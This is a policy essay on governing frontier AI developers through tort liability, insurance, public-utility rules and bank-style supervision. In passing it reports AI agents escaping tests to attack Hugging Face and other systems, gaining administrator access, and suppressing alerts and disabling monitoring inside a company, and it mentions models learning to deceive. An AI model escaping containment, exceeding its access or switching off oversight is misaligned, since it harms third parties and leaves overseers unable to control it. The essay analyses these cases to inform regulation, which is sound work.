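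A reward of this kind works only on developers that want it. A developer with more to gain from secrecy could decline it and would still have no duty to tell officials anything, so policymakers would have to rely more on the threat of liability for accidents.

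## Can lawsuits and insurance make developers pay for accidents?

If an escaped agent wipes a clinic's records, the clinic can sue the developer in tort even though the two never dealt with each other. The clinic has to prove different things depending on whether the court applies negligence, strict liability or product liability.

### Negligence and the Hand test

To win a negligence case, the clinic must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused the damage by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand turned the question of reasonable care into a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and Hand asked whether keeping him aboard would have been worth the cost. In the modern version of his test, a company that skips a precaution is negligent if

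B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would have lowered the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

Suppose that monitoring a test around the clock costs $200,000 and cuts the chance that an agent escapes and does $10 million of damage from 5% to 1%. The monitoring prevents an average of 4% × $10 million = $400,000 of damage, more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If it cost $600,000, the developer could reasonably skip it.

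Jurors rarely see the formula. In California, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. A developer can point out that its rivals take no more care than it does, but Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners were negligent for not carrying radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them. AI developers could face a similar ruling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

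### Strict liability and defective products

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with explosives and apply strict liability, which makes a defendant pay however careful it was. He argues that negligence law doesn't make a developer pay when nobody knows of a precaution that would have worked. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, because courts can find a company negligent for going ahead with an activity at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014, for example, that a drug company breaks its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take.

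Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would keep useful models off the market. A model that finds software flaws helps hackers, but it may help hospitals and banks more by letting them repair the flaws first. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage from attacks but couldn't collect from everyone the model had protected. A court can consider those benefits in a negligence case.

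Product liability mixes the two approaches. American courts usually hold a seller strictly liable for a manufacturing defect but often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. State courts haven't clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, and the two sides later agreed to settle. Florida's attorney general has also accused OpenAI of breaking product liability law, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. But product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would be little use against a developer whose model escaped during a test.

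Negligence law covers a developer's testing, but it rarely compensates people who have only lost money. If an AI sales agent tricks a pensioner out of $20,000, the pensioner may have no claim against the developer, which was careless but didn't intend fraud. A company may also get no compensation if an agent repeatedly enters its database without doing damage, even if the company spends heavily on investigating. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill these gaps by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

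Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. In 1863 an English court held that a jury could infer negligence from the accident itself when a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. He would let jurors draw the same inference when a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Victims would then depend less on expert witnesses. These can be hard to find because many independent evaluators once worked for the developers and still need their permission to test unreleased models.

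### No regulator has to know what to require

A great advantage of liability over regulation is that officials don't have to work out in advance which precautions are necessary. Legislators writing detailed safety rules in 2023 would probably have concentrated on what chatbots tell their users, and might have missed agents escaping from tests. A duty to take reasonable care covers both risks. The developer, which knows its models best, chooses the precautions and pays damages if it chooses badly.

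Lawsuits can also reveal facts. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, the family's lawyers would have had less reason to investigate the testing, because they could have won without showing that it was poor.

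The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than officials do, but worse when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, so there is a case for using liability and supplementing it.

### When the loss exceeds everything the company owns

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. In the last column of the table, the developer has to pay for any accident, up to everything it owns.

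| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under the Hand test, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm (0.4% × $200 billion). But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so the extra safety is worth just $20 million to it (0.4% × $5 billion), and the basic programme is its cheapest choice.

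Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability in such cases, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability. His figures support this only in part. If the court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer will adopt it, since $50 million is less than the $60 million that the basic one really costs. But if the court would insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer will save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, so the stricter standard would lead to less care.

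A developer worth $1 trillion could pay the whole $200 billion and would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule. But Ramakrishnan also considers accidents that cost trillions, which no developer could pay for. And a developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may take bigger risks while the lawsuits continue, because only a huge success could save it.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

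When a developer tests its model for a danger, it creates a record that a victim's lawyers can later use to show what the model could do and that the company knew. Proof of that knowledge can bring punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The developer can cite the same tests as evidence of care, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability still discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. That matters more in AI than in most industries because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

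Liability may also encourage riskier releases. When customers use a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can keep logs that would help a victim trace an attack. If the developer lets people download the model instead, proving which model the attacker used becomes harder.

In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said that detailed rules might be premature. He has since changed his mind, because AI is now developing highly dangerous abilities. He suggests that legislators could increase the damages when a developer failed to look for a harm, disclose everything it knew about it and hire independent evaluators, or when it skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. They could also make directors pay personally after a catastrophe. But he doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials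 to have the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

### California's case against OpenAI

California filed its suit over the Hugging Face attack in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Its public nuisance and unfair competition claims don't require the state to find a victim with a large loss, and it didn't plead negligence.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, deliberately removed their usual safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. According to the state, agents also attacked public information websites, databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health records, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Much of the alleged harm is still a risk, and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*,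 reports that the state fears harm to power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks.

The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, which means removing the nuisance. Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. Abatement can be expensive. In California's earlier nuisance case, lead paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

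OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that a danger that never reached most Californians isn't a public nuisance, since the statute requires an effect on a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI has said publicly that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. That would be a weak defence to a negligence claim because, as the tugboat case showed, a common practice in an industry can still be negligent. No ruling had been reported by early December.

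The suit also shows how a developer's disclosures can be used against it. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that the attorney general cites both findings against the company. The state has good reason to use this evidence, but lawyers for other developers may now advise their clients to publish less.

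### What legislators changed in 2025 and 2026

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by saying that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Another new California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and lets people injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

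The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress that hasn't passed, would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. Other proposals would give developers some protection from lawsuits in return for certification.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But companies can't claim under the directive, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

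### When an insurer acts as a regulator

Insurance could deal with the problem of developers that can't pay for accidents. Suppose the law required the company in the table to insure against the full $200 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The company would then choose the comprehensive programme, because that programme and its insurance would cost $400 million in total, compared with $2.01 billion for the basic programme and its insurance.

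Insurance encourages safety only if the insurer can tell which developers have better safety programmes. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would give them no reason to pay for better safety. They might even become more careless because somebody else would pay for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can vary their prices, inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have also charged too little to win business, rewarded customers for superficial compliance and even encouraged them to hide information.

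Exclusions, the clauses that set out what a policy doesn't cover, can encourage developers to prevent accidents, but they don't always. An insurer that covers escaped agents only if the developer monitors its tests gives the developer a reason to monitor them. An insurer that excludes all AI accidents protects itself but doesn't change the developer's behaviour, unless the developer needs the cover to stay in business. Since January 2026, a set of standard forms for American business insurance has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

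Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, but they may not care about a stranger's loss, and optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout would require cover for catastrophes alone, since simply requiring broad insurance would probably achieve little. The cover would preferably come from a single specialised insurer that the leading developers own together. Without competitors, this insurer would have no reason to cut prices to win customers. Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would just be insuring itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from such a law, but the proposal addresses the main reasons insurers fail as regulators.

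### The nuclear precedent

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar system for American nuclear power. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. At current figures, compensation comes from two layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paying no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.

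With about 95 reactors in the scheme, this provides roughly $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. In a serious accident, operators must waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families within days, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. The second layer also gives each company a reason to care how safely its competitors run their reactors. After the accident, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants, and that body's ratings affect what operators pay for insurance.

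Frontier developers could afford a larger fund. Five of them could match the second layer by promising about $3.2 billion each, which is less than three weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But even $16.3 billion may be far too little. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion). A cap on liability also weakens the incentive to take care, as bankruptcy does.

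Insurers also have an easier job with reactors than they would with AI. A reactor stays in one place for decades and engineers understand how it works, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Nuclear insurers have never had to supervise reactors alone, because a federal agency licenses every plant and keeps inspectors there. The nuclear scheme is therefore a precedent for combining insurance with regulation rather than replacing regulation with insurance. Most early operators were electric utilities with captive customers, and officials let them recover the cost of their insurance through their prices.

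## Should AI developers be regulated as public utilities?

Most American households can't choose who delivers their electricity, so state officials limit what the company charges and make it connect everyone who pays. Public utility regulation imposes duties like these on companies that provide essential services. Matt Huber and Holly Buck argue in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) that the most capable AI models have enough in common with electric infrastructure to justify similar rules. Some developers also like the comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman, *AI as a Public Utility*, 2026).

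### From inns to power stations

The duties of public utilities are much older than electric companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century. A traveller who reached a village after dark had nowhere else to sleep and might have paid almost any price. Farmers also often depended on a single mill, and custom fixed the share of the grain that the miller could keep.

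In the 1870s, much of the American Midwest's grain passed through 14 large warehouses in Chicago. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on their prices each year. Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. The Court relied on a seventeenth-century English idea that the public may control private property "affected with a public interest".

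Railways charged some shippers more than others and gave Standard Oil secret rebates. Congress banned such discrimination in 1887, let a federal commission set maximum rates in 1906, and extended the commission's powers to telephones in 1910. By then, states were setting up their own commissions to control electricity prices.

In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld New York's minimum price for milk and abandoned the idea that only special kinds of business could face price control. Congress therefore wouldn't have to prove in court that an AI model resembles a grain warehouse, one of the businesses whose prices the Court had earlier let states control. Those earlier cases are still useful for judging whether this kind of regulation would do any good.

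### Does AI fit the pattern?

Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explains that officials recognised utilities by the features they tended to share rather than by a checklist. Blacksmiths who shod horses once counted as utilities. Utilities usually supplied something that many other businesses needed, as AI developers do. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half the companies in two recent intakes at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, were building AI applications, mostly on other companies' models.

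Utilities also tend to sell services that customers can't easily resell. If a miller charges one baker less for flour than another, the baker who pays less can sell some to the other, which limits how far the miller can favour anyone. Railway passengers can't resell a journey this way, so the railway doesn't face that limit. AI is somewhere in between, because customers do resell access to models, but a developer that notices can close the account.

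The remaining feature is weak competition, which can arise when one company can serve everybody most cheaply, when customers find it too expensive to switch, or when a network becomes more valuable as more people join it. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares alone bring the concentration index to 2,770, well above the 1,800 level in the merger guidelines.

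But OpenAI had half of that market at the end of 2023, so a leading position can disappear quickly. Many applications also let users choose between models from several developers, whereas households can't choose between water suppliers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that customers may face a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits them for a few months before another takes its place. They add that if models become better than people at improving themselves, one developer might stay ahead permanently.

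### The tools

Legislators can choose among several rules, and an industry may need only one or two of them.

| Tool | Older example | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed entry | A state approves a new power line only if the public needs it | A new developer needs permission to enter the market |
| Duty to serve | An inn with a free room must take any well-behaved traveller who can pay | A developer can't turn customers away without a good reason |
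| Equal treatment | Railways can't give favoured shippers secret rebates | Similar customers get the same price, speed and reliability |
| Price control | A commission approves electricity prices | A commission approves the price of using a model |
| Separation of business lines | From 1908, railways couldn't carry most goods that they had produced themselves | A cloud company can't own a model developer |
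| Universal access | Telephone companies pay into a fund that supports rural areas, schools and libraries | Developers pay for schools and clinics to use AI |

Markets alone may leave some people without a service that would benefit them. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because long lines to scattered customers were unprofitable. The federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives, which built the lines, and within about twenty years nearly every farm had power. People need less of this help to get access to AI, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use a chatbot, but a village clinic may still be unable to afford an AI agent that works all day.

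### How a commission would set the price

Regulators traditionally set a utility's prices so that it can cover its costs and pay its investors a fair return:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (invested capital × fair rate of return)

Suppose a model provider spends $6 billion a year on operations, including the wear on its chips, and has $20 billion invested in data centres and models. If a commission decides that 9% is a fair return, the provider may take in $6 billion + (9% × $20 billion) = $7.8 billion a year. If customers use 5,000 trillion tokens a year, the price comes to $1.56 per million tokens.

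This formula rewards spending on equipment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company will invest too much if regulators allow it a higher return than investors require. Suppose regulators allow 9% and investors would accept 7%. To add capacity, the provider can either pay engineers $300 million to make its software more efficient or buy $2 billion of chips that last five years. If the engineers count as an operating cost, customers repay the $300 million and investors gain nothing. If the provider buys the chips, customers pay $400 million for wear and a $180 million return in the first year alone. Investors required only $140 million, so they gain an extra $40 million and prefer the wasteful option.

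A utility commission can refuse to let a company charge customers for wasteful spending. To do this with an AI provider, it would have to know how many chips the provider needs, and the provider knows that far better than any official. Failed training runs would be even harder to handle. In 1989 the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania make investors rather than customers bear the cost of nuclear plants that electricity companies had planned and then cancelled. If a commission treated an abandoned model the same way, investors would demand a higher return to cover the risk, but making customers pay would give the provider less reason to plan its training carefully.

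Falling costs create a more basic problem, because a regulated price could be out of date by the time it is approved. American commissions often take most of a year to decide a price case. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, if costs justified a price of $1.56 in January, they would justify only 12 cents for the same performance the next January.

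Britain used a faster method when it privatised its telephone company in 1984. Prices could rise each year by no more than inflation minus three percentage points, and the company kept whatever it saved beyond that. To use this method for AI, officials would have to order price cuts of about 92% a year, ignoring inflation. If they ordered 80% instead, the provider could charge 2.6 times its costs, while at 97% it would have to sell at less than half of cost. A provider could also get around a per-token price limit by training its model to use more tokens per answer.

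Competition already does much to keep prices down for customers who are content with a model a few months behind the best. Price control would make sense only for the newest models, which are the hardest to price, and only if one developer stayed ahead for years. Requiring developers to treat customers equally seems more promising because officials can compare the prices two customers pay without deciding what either price should be.

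### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Sitaraman stresses that public utility law never applied a single plan to every industry. Legislators have to decide which of the four layers of the AI supply chain need regulation and which tools suit each. He and his colleagues at Vanderbilt have proposed different rules for different layers.

For chips, Narechania and Sitaraman favour industrial policy, such as government support for new factories, as long as it doesn't simply strengthen the dominant companies. A price limit would not address their main worry, that so much production depends on so few suppliers. Applications need the least regulation of this kind, since many companies already make them.

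The cloud is the most natural candidate for utility rules. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* points to economies of scale and the enormous cost of building data centres. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite an FTC investigation, which found that one large cloud company had given its partner, a big AI developer, priority over a start-up for the best chips. A rule requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally would address that directly. A 2025 plan, summarised in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would also require these companies to separate their business lines and to make their services work with one another, so that customers could leave more easily.

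Separation removes a company's motive to favour its own products and is simpler than watching for favouritism. *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2024) suggests that cloud providers might have to stay out of businesses that rely on the cloud to reach customers. Google would then have to give up either its cloud or its AI models. Applying the same rule between models and applications would be drastic, because OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT. Separation can also keep out the companies best able to compete. For that reason, Congress let American telephone and cable companies into each other's markets in 1996, as Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* recounts. The regional telephone companies then merged with each other, so removing the barriers didn't guarantee competition either.

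### Equal treatment and the Windsurf dispute

In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose programming assistant relied heavily on Claude, for about $3 billion. Anthropic gave Windsurf about five days' notice before cutting its direct access to some Claude models, and some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own programming assistant, Claude Code, so weakening Windsurf reduced its competition. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

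Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute that would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability and access. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that providers could still offer cheaper and more expensive plans, but they would have to treat everyone on the same plan alike. They also couldn't charge customers for switching to another model or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer.

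The draft takes its main rule from a 1934 telephone statute. Its drafters believe the rule would have protected Windsurf, but that is less certain than they suggest, because the draft doesn't define what counts as being in a similar situation to other customers. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main rival isn't. Unlike telephone customers, who couldn't build a rival network by making calls, an AI developer can use a competitor's service to build a rival product by training a model on its answers.

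Congress would probably have to enact a rule like this. The Federal Communications Commission adopted equal-treatment rules for internet providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) warns against relying on laws written for other industries and calls on Congress to create an expert agency. Copying a sentence from telephone law is consistent with this advice if the new agency can work out how it applies to AI.

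### Could Anthropic have withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

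A strict duty to serve would have made this impossible, because any hospital could have demanded access to the model to check its systems, and so could a criminal using a convincing website to pose as a legitimate organization. But if Anthropic had served only its chosen partners, a hospital outside the group would have had to wait while others repaired their software.

Utility law has dealt with dangerous services. In 2009, the Union Pacific railway asked a federal board whether it could refuse to carry chlorine, a poisonous gas, on long routes through big cities when customers could buy it from closer suppliers. The board ruled that the railway had to carry the chlorine, because other federal agencies had set safety rules for such shipments and a railway that could follow them couldn't decide for itself that the risk was too high.

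The same approach to Mythos would let an agency decide which customers qualify for access. The agency might require them to prove their identity, employ security staff and keep records of what they ask the model. Anthropic would have to serve every applicant that met those conditions, including competitors, as far as it had capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and an official could limit favouritism by checking whether an investor had received access before an equally careful rival. But no American agency has this job, and an official who knew less than Anthropic about the model might approve customers too freely.

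Ramzanali and Rajan accept that providers should be able to refuse service because of security risks, but their draft needs correcting on this point. Under its list of exceptions, nothing in the section requires a provider to do certain things, one of which is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a provider from protecting anyone and doesn't allow it to refuse a customer for safety reasons. A judge would probably understand what they meant, but Anthropic's lawyers would want clearer wording before the company refused service to a customer such as a hospital.

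A badly written exception could make people less safe. The draft covers models that a company offers to others, so a developer that feared a discrimination suit could keep a dangerous model to itself. Defenders would lose the early access that made the restricted release worthwhile, while the developer could still use the model.

Anthropic found a partial answer in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A rule based on the request applies to every customer, so it is easier to reconcile with equal treatment than a list of chosen partners. But a hospital's security team may also get the weaker model, because its questions can look much like a hacker's.

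A duty to serve would also have weakened Anthropic's position against the Pentagon. An electricity company can't disconnect a weapons factory because it disapproves of weapons. If the law treated Claude like electricity, Anthropic could hardly have refused legal uses, such as searching commercially purchased location data. An equal-treatment rule is milder because it would let a developer ban surveillance if the ban applied to every customer. People who want less private power over public matters may prefer the full duty to serve, but it would leave Congress as the main protection against harmful uses that are legal.

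### Does utility status protect the incumbents?

Economists have long complained that utility regulation shelters the companies it is supposed to control, a form of regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Between 1950 and 1974, for example, America's airline regulator received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines and approved none.

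Sitaraman replies that businesses can benefit from utility law without having captured it. One purpose of utility law was to help industries grow, for example by building a reliable regional electricity system, and many of the businesses that benefited were the utilities' customers. The historian William Novak also disputes that companies were behind most such regulation. He argues that reformers created the commissions partly to stop companies from corrupting city councils and legislatures.

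The history of American telephone regulation offers evidence both for and against regulating AI developers as public utilities. AT&T once forbade customers to attach anything to its telephones, even a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private. Federal regulators backed the company until a court overruled them in 1956. But from 1968 the same regulators made AT&T accept other companies' equipment, and later rules let computer services use the telephone network on fair terms. Those decisions helped make the early internet possible.

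The risk of protecting incumbent AI developers comes mainly from requiring a licence to enter the market. If officials could reject a new developer because the public already has enough models, they would shield OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition, as the airline regulator shielded the established airlines. A licence that depends only on safety would be less harmful, though its cost could still keep small companies out. Equal-treatment rules generally help newcomers, because they are the most likely to need a larger rival's model.

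Even an equal-treatment rule needs care over whom it covers and what it makes public. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has no minimum size, so a five-person start-up offering a model would have the same duties as Google. It would also make every provider publish all its prices and discounts. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because the companies could see at once when a rival offered a discount. With three large providers, it would be safer to report discounts to officials in confidence.

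### Why developers like the comparison

Some early utility executives favored regulation. In 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, urged his colleagues to accept public control of their prices in return for exclusive territories. Theodore Vail of AT&T made a similar case for telephones a decade later. Both men wanted protection from competitors, and a predictable return made it cheaper to borrow the large sums they needed.

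Frontier developers need huge sums too. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then quickly withdrew the idea. Calling AI a utility makes such help sound more reasonable, since governments don't let the electricity supply fail. It also suggests to investors that customers will keep paying every month whatever happens to the economy.

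Altman's comparison doesn't commit OpenAI to limiting its profits or serving its rivals. A government that guarantees a developer's debts could require both, as well as access to the developer's accounts. It would also take on some of the developer's risk, as governments do when they back banks, and would have a strong reason to check how the company was run before anything went wrong.

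## Could AI developers be supervised as banks and brokers are?

American officials approve drugs one product at a time but supervise each bank as a whole company, because hiring a careless manager can make a bank more dangerous but doesn't change the pills already on pharmacy shelves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI developers are more like banks.

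### Regulating the company instead of the model

They call their approach entity-based regulation because the law would apply to a developer based on its size or spending, whatever models it makes. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year or plans to in this one.

Most earlier proposals based coverage on a feature of the model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it spent longer reasoning about each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the operations lost when a training run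 fails and restarts from an earlier point, and those used when one model writes training material for another. If two states counted differently, the same model could be covered in one but not the other.

A law can target uses of AI instead, but it then reaches far more people. Under a Texas bill from 2025, an employer who asked a chatbot to help write a job advertisement might have had to prepare an assessment of the algorithm's effects. The employer could also do little about a model that had learned during training to deceive people.

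Some dangers extend beyond any one model. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded training method, or an employee could sabotage the system that monitors tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weak model that has such information. Each might be fairly safe alone, but not if they worked together.

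The law could require a covered developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using. The reports would cover experimental models like those behind the Hugging Face attack, whereas California's SB 53 requires test reports only when a model is released. Because reports would be due at regular intervals, nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The duty also wouldn't depend on finding a dangerous ability, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by not looking for one.

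A developer might try to avoid supervision by splitting $1.2 billion of spending among three subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. Officials would also probably notice the split, because there are so few frontier developers.

A bigger problem is that a company spending much less than $1 billion could release a downloadable model that helps somebody make a virus. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, since some risks will appear first in the most advanced systems.

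SB 53 mixes the two approaches. It covers developers based on computing power and places heavier duties on those with high revenue. Spending seems a better measure than revenue, because a developer that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing may still be training dangerous models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do. The possibilities they list range from occasional disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

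### Examiners inside the company

Bank supervision is close to the strict end of that range. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site or visit continually. They read internal reports, question managers and demand changes before anyone has lost money. Most of what they find stays confidential, which makes it easier for a bank to be frank with them.

Supervisors can also stop a bank from growing. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion until it improved its controls. The cap lasted until 2025.

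The Federal Reserve runs stress tests to check whether large banks could survive a crisis. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, adjusted for risk, and $10 billion of its shareholders' money to absorb losses. Officials imagine a deep recession and estimate that the bank would lose $4 billion. It would have $6 billion left, or 6% of its risk-adjusted assets. The minimum is 4.5%, so it passes. In normal times it must keep roughly 8.5% (4.5% + 4%), so that the imagined recession wouldn't take it below the minimum.

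An AI developer has no real equivalent of this cushion. Money can compensate the victims of an escaped agent, as insurance does, but it can't stop the agent. A more useful test of the developer's monitoring would be for officials to secretly plant an agent that tries to leave a sealed test environment, then time how long the staff take to notice. OpenAI would have failed such a test in July, since it learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

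The biggest banks face stricter rules because their failure would hurt everyone else. Since 2010, a council of American regulators has also been able to designate other financial companies whose failure would do similar harm. It designated four, including the insurer MetLife. A judge cancelled MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the council had ignored the cost of designation to the company, and by 2018 the council had ended the other three designations. An AI developer could deserve designation even if its models had no unusually dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day, in which one hidden flaw could make businesses' software fail across the economy.

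Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar to bank supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November essay. Evaluators would work inside the leading laboratories, developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside tests, and the government could block a risky training run. A developer that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is fair, because an order freezing a competitor's training run would be worth a great deal to Anthropic. But officials could limit the cost to start-ups by applying the rules only to companies that spend very large sums.

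A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act contains many of the same ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators inside each company would test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much the developer puts into building them, much as the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months.

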